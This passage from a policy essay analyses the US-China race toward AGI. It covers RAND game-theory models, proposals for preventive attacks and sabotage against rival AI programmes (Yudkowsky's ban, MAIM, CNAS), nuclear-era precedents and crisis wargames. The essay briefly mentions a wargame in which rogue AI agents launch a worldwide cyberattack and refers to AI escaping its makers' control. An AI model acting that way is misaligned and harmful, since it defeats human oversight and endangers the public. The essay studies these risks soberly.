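Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again in each round until AGI arrives. If one country cheats, the other can then punish it by accelerating permanently. This threat works badly if both know which round will be the last. Neither has any reason to hold back in that round, so neither has any reason to hold back in the round before it, and so on back to the start. If nobody knows when the game will end, the threat can keep both at the baseline pace. It works best when AGI is unlikely to arrive in any one round and careful development brings better returns in the meantime.

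If the returns before AGI arrives are the same at either pace, cooperation requires the shared loss to exceed the gain from accelerating alone multiplied by the chance that AGI arrives in the current round. With a gain of 2.4 and a 10% chance per round, a loss of over 0.24 is enough, a tenth of what the single game requires. The threshold is lower because the cheater's head start lasts only one round and usually ends before AGI arrives.

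A round in this calculation is the time a country needs to notice that its rival has cheated and respond. Faster inspection therefore helps in the same way as a smaller prize. It also reduces the need for a shared fear of catastrophe. Even a government that thinks talk of extinction is absurd may hold back if a race would be expensive and its rival would quickly match any acceleration.

The same reasoning suggests that cooperation becomes harder as AGI gets closer. Transformer reports that three ideas became popular in American policy circles after ChatGPT's release: AGI was imminent, it would arrive suddenly, and whoever got there first would gain lasting dominance. In RAND's model, if AGI is imminent, it is more likely to arrive before anyone can punish a cheater. A sudden arrival would plausibly make a small lead more valuable, and lasting dominance would make winning more valuable. All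 three ideas favour racing, and none of them is about extinction. However, a researcher who warns that AI could take over within a year also tells governments that AGI is imminent.

#### Mutual sabotage

A second RAND model, in Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), assumes a more hostile relationship between the United States and China. It starts with a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperation produces the most economic growth, but the two countries end up sabotaging each other. Root then adds repeated play, the option of striking first, and "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might make possible. Each addition makes the competition worse. Cooperation to stop AGI from spreading becomes possible when he includes dangers that build up over time and threaten everyone, such as misuse or AI that does not do what its makers intend.

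Repetition makes the rivalry worse in Root's model but can support cooperation in the other RAND report, so repetition alone does not ensure cooperation. In both RAND models and *The Manhattan Trap*, a danger that threatens both countries gives them a reason to cooperate. This counts against the claim that any alarm encourages racing, but only as a matter of logic. Racing looks worse to anyone who subtracts a large enough harm from its benefits, and none of the models shows that real governments make this calculation.

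### Chosen payoffs

Nobody has measured how much Washington or Beijing would value winning. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out the prisoner's dilemma that they think advocates of racing have in mind, and warn readers to focus on the order of the payoffs rather than the specific numbers. The order is enough to distinguish a prisoner's dilemma from a trust dilemma. But it is not enough to work out how much trust a government in a trust dilemma needs before it will cooperate, or therefore how good inspections would have to be.

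Experts also disagree about the order. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents even from superintelligence, and others who think spies would soon wipe out any lead. Either would make the prize smaller. Sarah Kreps, in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), argues that faster development could stabilize relations between the powers, which would reduce the harm from racing. If that harm became a net benefit, accelerating would be best for both countries in RAND's model, but Abraham and colleagues consider such a benefit implausible.

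Small changes in the assumptions can also remove the dilemma. In the worked example, one racing country does as much damage as two. Suppose instead that each country that races lowers everyone's payoff by 2. Mutual racing would then give −3 and halting alone −2, so a country would do better to halt whatever its rival did. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that their results could change if two accelerating countries were more dangerous than one. They also count no catastrophic harm from AGI developed at the baseline pace, an assumption that people who want to ban superintelligence would reject.

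The RAND report assumes that both governments see the risks and benefits the same way. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than missiles or planes, and that tests of its abilities are imprecise, so two governments could each believe they were ahead. They also expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Governments that did so would ignore both the prize and the danger, and might be playing an ordinary game about trade and military technology. The evidence on what China's leaders believe is too mixed to show which game they think they are playing.

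### Governments and companies

Models that treat each country as a single player leave out the people who gain from a race even if their country does not. A company that avoids an expensive safety rule, for example, gains whether or not America wins. Trump used the race to argue against state AI laws, and *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes other officials and AI companies making the same argument against regulation.

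Companies may be the main players. According to a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, the contest between the United States and China is largely a fiction, and the real race to AGI is among companies, most of them based in the United States. Abraham and colleagues assume that governments set the pace and companies follow, although they list private firms among the actors that future models should include.

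The more players there are, the more confident each must be in every rival before it halts. Suppose five companies face the payoffs in the table's second column, and one company racing is enough to cause the damage. Each should halt only if it thinks there is a better than even chance that all four rivals will. If the rivals decide independently, each has to be about 84% likely to halt, compared with 50% when there is only one rival.

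Companies in the same country have an advantage over rival states because one government can make rules for all of them. Congress could require every American laboratory to slow down, so none would have to trust the others to do so voluntarily. No authority can impose rules on both the United States and China, so they would still need inspections. Each government would also need control over its own companies before it could promise the other that they would stop.

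## Preventive attack on a rival's AI programme

In most game models of an AI race, each country chooses only how fast to build. A government that feared losing could also hold its rival back by bombing a data centre, corrupting its software or killing the researchers who run it. Critics of AI warnings fear that leaders who keep hearing AI described as a doomsday technology will start to see such an attack as reasonable.

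No government is known to have attacked a rival's AI programme to stop it from reaching AGI, so researchers have to rely on theory, expert judgment, simulated crises and the history of attacks on nuclear programmes.

### When an attack looks worthwhile

A simple rule shows how the description of a danger can change a decision. Suppose that a government attacks if

(chance the attack works) × (chance the rival otherwise succeeds) × (perceived loss) > cost of attacking.

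The left side is the loss the government expects to avoid. The table applies the rule to five cases, with numbers invented for illustration.

| Case | Attack works | Rival succeeds | Perceived loss | Loss avoided | Cost | Attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious loss | 0.5 | 0.3 | 50 | 7.5 | 10 | No |
| Catastrophic loss | 0.5 | 0.3 | 100 | 15 | 10 | Yes |
| Serious loss, rival close to success | 0.5 | 0.6 | 50 | 15 | 10 | Yes |
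| Catastrophic loss, well-protected rival | 0.2 | 0.3 | 100 | 6 | 10 | No |
| Catastrophic loss, rival likely to retaliate | 0.5 | 0.3 | 100 | 15 | 40 | No |

The top two rows differ only in their description of the loss. The rival has made no progress and the attacker's weapons are no better, but the government now attacks because it thinks losing would be twice as bad. The decision switches to attack at a loss of about 67. As the middle row shows, a warning that the rival is close to success can have the same effect without mentioning catastrophe. Leaders who expect a catastrophe may still hold back if an attack would probably fail or start a wider war.

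The results are more extreme when everyone on Earth could die, and they depend on a probability that nobody knows how to measure. If a government thought a rival's project had a 30% chance of killing all eight billion people, an attack with a 50% chance of stopping it would save 1.2 billion lives on average. Under the rule, the government should then attack even if doing so was certain to start a war that killed a billion. If the project had only a 1% chance of killing everyone, the same attack would save 40 million lives on average. A 5% risk of starting that war would kill 50 million on average, so under the rule the government should not attack.

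Fear of extinction is a poor reason to attack only one rival. If any laboratory could lose control of its AI, bombing Chinese laboratories would leave the catastrophe almost as likely as before, because American ones would still be running. The fear justifies force mainly when a government wants to impose a ban on everyone, or when it trusts its own scientists to control AI that others cannot.

### Yudkowsky's call for a ban

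Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed a ban of this kind in *TIME* magazine in March 2023, two months before the extinction statement. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut It All Down*, he predicted that if anyone built a superhuman AI under present conditions, everyone on Earth would die. He wanted an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. He wrote that if a country outside the agreement built a forbidden cluster of chips, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", and that nuclear powers should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent such training.

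Some readers took this as a call for violence. Yudkowsky replied that he had called for laws and a treaty, that all laws and treaties are ultimately backed by force, and that he had said openly what enforcement might require so others could argue that it was not worth it. He has also opposed attacks by individuals on AI companies. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares argue that governments should try diplomacy first and bomb only as a last resort.

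These clarifications answer the charge of recklessness, but a country that never signed the treaty could still be bombed for breaking it. Yudkowsky's proposal is also the clearest case of using the danger to humanity to justify an extraordinary measure. Like Bertrand Russell, he was not a nationalist. He told readers to "frame nothing as a conflict between national interests", and his ban would have stopped American companies first, because they were training the largest systems.

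His essay did not persuade the officials who could have acted on it. When a reporter raised it at a White House briefing that week, the press secretary joked about his delivery, and no government has since offered to enforce a ban this way. His case shows only that fear for humanity can lead an individual to endorse force.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In March 2025, two years after his organisation released the extinction statement, Dan Hendrycks published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They expect rivals to sabotage any state's attempt to dominate the others through AI. They call this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War arrangement in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one in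 return.

In the RAND essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr quotes the central argument for a preventive attack, which is that other states may not survive a rival losing control of a superintelligence, or what the rival does with it if it keeps control. A government that accepts this doesn't need to decide whether AI can be controlled, because it stands to lose almost everything either way. The argument can therefore persuade officials who think talk of extinction is absurd.

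Sabotage could range from secret operations that spoil a training run to missile strikes on data centres. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* also includes the energy supply that training depends on among the possible targets. Hendrycks and his co-authors think sabotage is easy enough that MAIM already describes the great powers' situation, but they also recommend that governments act on it. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, which presents the proposal to a wider public, calls on the United States to make clear that a rival's attempt to build superintelligence "will provoke retaliation". It also recommends stronger cyberattack capabilities and closer surveillance of foreign AI programmes.

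Gideon Futerman's complaint about Leopold Aschenbrenner applies here too. If Chinese officials read that influential Americans regard sabotage as the normal response to a rival's AI project, they have a reason to prepare for it and to plan sabotage of their own. Hendrycks could answer that rivals have this incentive whether or not anyone writes about it, and that they are less likely to start a war by accident if they know the rules.

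#### Would it be stable?

Three RAND researchers criticised the plan within months, in Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. In his later essay, Mazarr summarises their objections:

- Neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons, so the threat is hard to believe.
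- Spies are unlikely to learn enough about a rival's progress to justify starting a war, and there is no obvious point at which to attack.
- A country that reached superintelligence before its rival attacked could use it to block the attack, which rewards haste.
- Each side would watch the other so anxiously that a mistake could set off an attack.

He also thinks MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence. The superpowers avoided direct war during the Cold War because each could retaliate after being hit, so neither gained by striking first. Under MAIM, each side must be ready to strike first.

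The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* raises a different objection, that threats won't stop governments from racing. It argues that both governments may know the technology could ruin everyone, yet fear the other side getting it even more. Each therefore ignores the danger, because both share it but only the winner gets the prize. This overstates the case, because a country still suffers in a shared disaster, and RAND's game models show that a large enough shared loss can make holding back the better choice. The objection is stronger when leaders think they can control what they build.

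Hendrycks and Adam Khoja answered the critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). They propose a clearer threshold for rivals to watch for, the point at which AI systems do AI research by themselves and improve faster than people can follow. Their proposal also relies less on missiles than the critics suggest, since a state could use hackers or insiders. They reject trust as an alternative, and Patell and Guest quote them as saying that "states cannot trust that rivals won't use ASI [superintelligence] against them".

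A proposed red line helps only if outsiders can see when a company crosses it, and automated research inside a laboratory would be much harder to see than a missile silo. Secret sabotage is also hard to distinguish from an accident. Because training runs fail for ordinary reasons, a government that expects sabotage may blame a rival for an ordinary failure, or may miss a deliberate warning. Mazarr and his colleagues therefore seem right that MAIM would be unstable, though they may underestimate how much a few well-chosen acts of sabotage could slow a project.

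### Planning to stop China

Jacob Stokes, a former White House official now at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, wants the United States to prepare in case China unexpectedly comes close to AGI first. In September 2026 he told an online event that the Pentagon, the National Security Agency and others should work out what intelligence they would need to justify extreme measures, including military strikes on Chinese data centres. Quick Luddite Notes' *Look who wants to start another war!* quotes the *South China Morning Post*'s report of his remarks.

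Stokes was proposing preparation, and armed forces prepare for many wars they never fight. But he has also written that Washington should consider striking before China develops AGI. The recommendations at the start of CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) include simulating how Washington could intervene against a Chinese AGI project, preparing to steal the technology if China develops it first, and putting AGI on the agenda of talks with Beijing. They do not mention strikes.

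The reasoning behind this advice is not especially alarmist. CNAS doubts that AGI would automatically make either country dominant, since a state would still have to turn it into wealth and military power at a reasonable cost. It also finds that AGI is not the guiding aim of China's AI community in the way it is in Silicon Valley. CNAS lists loss of control as only one of five ways AGI could affect the balance of power. Analysts who think a rival might gain a large enough advantage can evidently list force as an option without using doomsday language.

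### How likely an attack is

Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash, two other RAND researchers, examined the odds of a preventive attack. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, took most of their framework from research on earlier wars. The later RAND edition names four things that shape the pressure to attack, according to Import AI, a newsletter by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic:

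- the kind of shift in the balance of power that leaders expect
- how well the available forms of attack would work
- what those attacks would cost
- whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable

The simple threshold rule does not include a leader's belief that war is inevitable, but that belief could matter a great deal. A leader who holds it will not count the war as a reason against attacking, and will consider only whether it is better to fight now or later.

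An attack is most likely if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, that the change will be rapid, and that the first country's lead will last. Aschenbrenner predicts almost exactly this, and so do companies that want investors to believe in their technology. None of these beliefs concerns human extinction. A warning of extinction would add to the pressure to attack only if it made leaders more convinced of AI's power, or if they feared a rival's mistakes more than their own.

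After considering three scenarios, Burdette and Demelash conclude that war is unlikely. They think a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one. This differs from the usual picture of MAIM, in which lagging countries sabotage the leader.

A country with an AGI monopoly might be quicker to attack than one trying to prevent a monopoly, because it would know that AGI was possible and would not have to act on a forecast. Its own AGI might also make the attack more likely to succeed and retaliation less dangerous. But the best historical parallel supports the conclusion that war is unlikely, since the United States did not use its nuclear monopoly after 1945 to stop the Soviet Union from building a bomb.

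The later RAND edition, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same finding, but it compares the chances of preventive attacks, which might not lead to war, whereas the working paper compares the chances of preventive war. A low probability of war therefore does not rule out sabotage. Both findings are analysts' judgments, and there are no past AGI races from which to calculate a rate. Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and his co-authors at the high end of expert opinion on this question and the RAND group at the low end.

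#### What governments did about nuclear programmes

The United States considered attacking China's nuclear weapons programme in the early 1960s, as William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson show from declassified documents in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000). President Kennedy thought a Chinese atomic bomb would be extremely dangerous, and in 1963 his officials discussed ways of stopping it, including with Soviet help, but the Soviet leadership showed no interest. In 1964 Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, argued that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power enough to justify the serious political damage and military risks of an attack. President Lyndon Johnson's advisers decided against an unprovoked attack that September, and China tested its first bomb a month later.

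This resembles the top two rows of the table in reverse, because a lower estimate of the loss was one reason not to attack. Officials also doubted that bombing would do more than delay the programme, and a presidential election was weeks away. Still, the episode is evidence that how officials describe a rival's future power can affect whether force looks worthwhile. It also shows that a government can be very alarmed without attacking.

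*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), by Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps, examines the cases between 1941 and 2000 in which a government attacked another country's nuclear programme or seriously considered doing so. Governments were more likely to do either when the two countries had fought before, when their foreign policies diverged and when the country with the programme was highly autocratic. The United States and China fought each other in Korea and disagree about a great deal. But the study covers programmes in countries that did not yet have nuclear weapons. China now has hundreds, so attacking it would be far more dangerous than it would have been in 1964.

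Success is also hard to predict. Israeli aircraft destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, but the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that the raid led Saddam Hussein to start a larger and more secret weapons programme. A country whose largest data centre was bombed might react the same way, and its companies would probably get government money more easily.

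In March 2026 Iran hit Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, retaliating after the United States and Israel attacked its military and senior leaders in February. Vogt and Kollars (2026) describe the strikes in *Data Center Warfare* and expect the largest AI sites to become valuable targets in future wars. The strikes show that missiles and drones can reach a data centre, but they are not evidence that fear of AI leads to preventive attack, because Iran was already at war and had no rival AGI project to stop.

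### Making an attack less attractive

Karl Mueller, a co-author of the RAND critique of MAIM, also studied how a country could keep others from attacking its AI projects. According to the summary in Perry World House's collection, a country can protect its data centres so that attacks are likely to fail, threaten to retaliate so that rivals expect to be harmed in return, or reassure rivals so that they see less reason to attack. Each approach changes a different part of the threshold rule. Retaliation works poorly against secret sabotage because the victim may not know whom to punish.

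Mueller distinguishes between what AGI can do and what leaders think it can do. In the same collection, James Fearon argues that nuclear deterrence would survive AGI, because an attacker could not hold a real-world rehearsal of a surprise attack on a rival's nuclear weapons, and the defender could use decoys or change its plans at random. If he is right, the main reason for a preventive attack is mistaken, but a leader who has not heard his argument or does not believe it could attack anyway. Miles Brundage, another contributor, warns of an "imperative to strike first" if a state thinks a rival is close to neutralising its deterrent.

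#### Can a country promise not to abuse its power?

Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince other governments that it would not "trample" them even if it could. Trampling is their word for the worst case, in which the United States uses a decisive strategic advantage to threaten another country's survival. A rival that expected this might prefer even a serious risk of nuclear war.

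They identify two obstacles. The first, which they call the power shift problem, is that a promise made today has to hold in a future where the United States is vastly stronger. Breaking a public promise normally damages a government's reputation, but a government with overwhelming power might not care. American voters might not punish a president for deceiving China either. An aggressive government could therefore promise restraint, wait until it had the advantage and then break its word.

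The type shift problem is that a government's intentions can change. A sincere president might lose an election, or might become more ambitious once domination was possible. China would have to trust people not yet in office with a power that nobody had ever held.

Patell and Guest think these obstacles are very hard to overcome if rivals are certain that the United States will gain such an advantage and would trample them. In practice, rivals may doubt that the advantage is possible, that America is on course to get it, or that America would use it in this way. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Chinese leaders give each of these a 50% chance if those before it are true. They would then see a one-in-eight chance that an American project leads to trampling. If an attack would work half the time and cost 10, as in most of the table, they would have to put the loss from being trampled above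 160 to justify it. If American promises reduced the last of the three chances to 25%, the loss would have to be above 320, so promises that rivals only partly believe can still prevent an attack.

The two researchers suggest ways to make such promises more believable. For example, the United States could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that its AI systems follow, or change who has the legal power to use those systems in war. They also discuss more speculative ideas, such as systems that degrade automatically. These proposals are meant to benefit the United States, since a war with a near-equal would do it immense harm even if it won.

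Recent talk by American leaders of military superiority and of winning the AI race works against reassurance, because it gives a Chinese official who hears it reason to raise all three estimates. In this respect, such talk is more provocative than warnings of extinction. A warning that AI might escape control does not imply that the United States intends to trample anyone.

#### Resilience

Mazarr doubts that superintelligence will arrive suddenly. He expects many small steps, with AI far ahead of people in some fields but not in others, so that no single moment gives one country total power. He therefore proposes an alternative to MAIM in which the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would also watch foreign progress closely, keep up its own, and make its infrastructure and society harder to damage.

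In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also prioritise resilience. They think the greatest danger comes from the expectation that the first country to reach AGI will have an overwhelming and lasting advantage. In RAND's podcast interview *AGI Rideout* (2026), Frelinger blames part of the instability on "self-induced fears" about AGI's consequences.

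Their strategy is attractive because it would help even if they were wrong about how AGI will arrive, but it could also make agreements harder. Proposals for an international halt depend on inspectors being able to find the largest data centres, and a country that hides and scatters its computers to protect them from missiles also hides them from inspectors. A suspicious rival might conclude that the country was preparing to race undisturbed.

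### Simulated crises

Researchers use role-playing games to study crises over AGI because there are no real ones to observe. RAND has developed a game called Breakwater to study preventive attack. According to RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026), the game is meant to show when competitors would use cyberattacks or military force to slow a rival, and how their beliefs about the speed of AI progress affect the risks they take. RAND describes its findings from the early games as initial observations and hypotheses.

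In two other RAND exercises, players acting as senior American officials treated uncertainty as a reason to gather information. In the Two Moonshots scenario, described in RAND's *Infinite Potential* report, China had launched a crash programme, and an American company then announced that it had reached AGI and wanted government support. The players focused on checking whether the technical claims were true and on building a government able to judge them. In the Robot Insurgency exercise, rogue AI agents launched a worldwide cyberattack, and much of the response depended on working out who or what was responsible.

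In another set of seven games, which RAND ran between June 2025 and April 2026, the designers wrote physical attacks on AI infrastructure into the story. In the scenario, China first stirred up American anger about AI and lost jobs, then attacked the infrastructure. According to the Societal Warfare report, the players struggled to identify the attacker in time to respond. Because the attacks were scripted, the games are evidence about American readiness, not about how likely China is to attack.

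*Intelligence Rising*, a game that Cambridge researchers helped create, has produced more conflict. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a session in Paris with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. Within an hour the American team had blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator announced that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. The moderator set those odds, so the result partly reflects the designers' beliefs.

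In Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024), the game's facilitators reviewed 43 sessions and found that races tended to destabilise the simulated world. International agreements often appeared but did not always hold. These findings come from the facilitators' recollections, and the players knew that no real city was at risk. To test whether doomsday language encourages force, researchers would have to brief half the groups on extinction and give the other half a calmer account of the same technology, then compare how many groups in each half attacked.

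### Clark's dilemma

If RAND is right that leaders are more likely to attack when they believe AGI will be immensely powerful, advisers who explain its power to them could make war more likely. In Import AI, Clark calls this a trap. Advisers can inform policymakers thoroughly about powerful AI, or mostly avoid the subject and hope that the machines create stability when they arrive. He writes that most people would find it crazy to keep leaders uninformed, but that this doesn't settle the question.

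Ignorance about superintelligence is also dangerous. A president who first heard about it during a crisis would have to rely on whichever advisers were present, possibly a company seeking help or a general seeking a list of targets. The government would also have had no reason to set up a channel to Beijing, pay for inspection technology or learn to tell real breakthroughs from boasts. During the missile gap scare, Americans overestimated Soviet strength until better intelligence corrected their estimates.

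Advisers can't keep governments ignorant of AI's power for long. AI companies advertise what their systems can do, and the Chinese military took notice of AlphaGo without anyone warning it of a catastrophe. If American advisers stayed silent, their government would still hear about AI's power, but perhaps only from people selling it.

Advisers can choose what to include in a warning. An adviser who tells a president only that AI will decide who rules the world makes losing the race seem worse and leaves out everything else that bears on an attack. The president also needs to know that a lead may be brief, that bombing may only delay a rival, that the rival has nuclear weapons, and that American laboratories could lose control of their AI too. When Robert Johnson warned his superiors in 1964 that China would get the bomb, he also explained why it was not worth a war.
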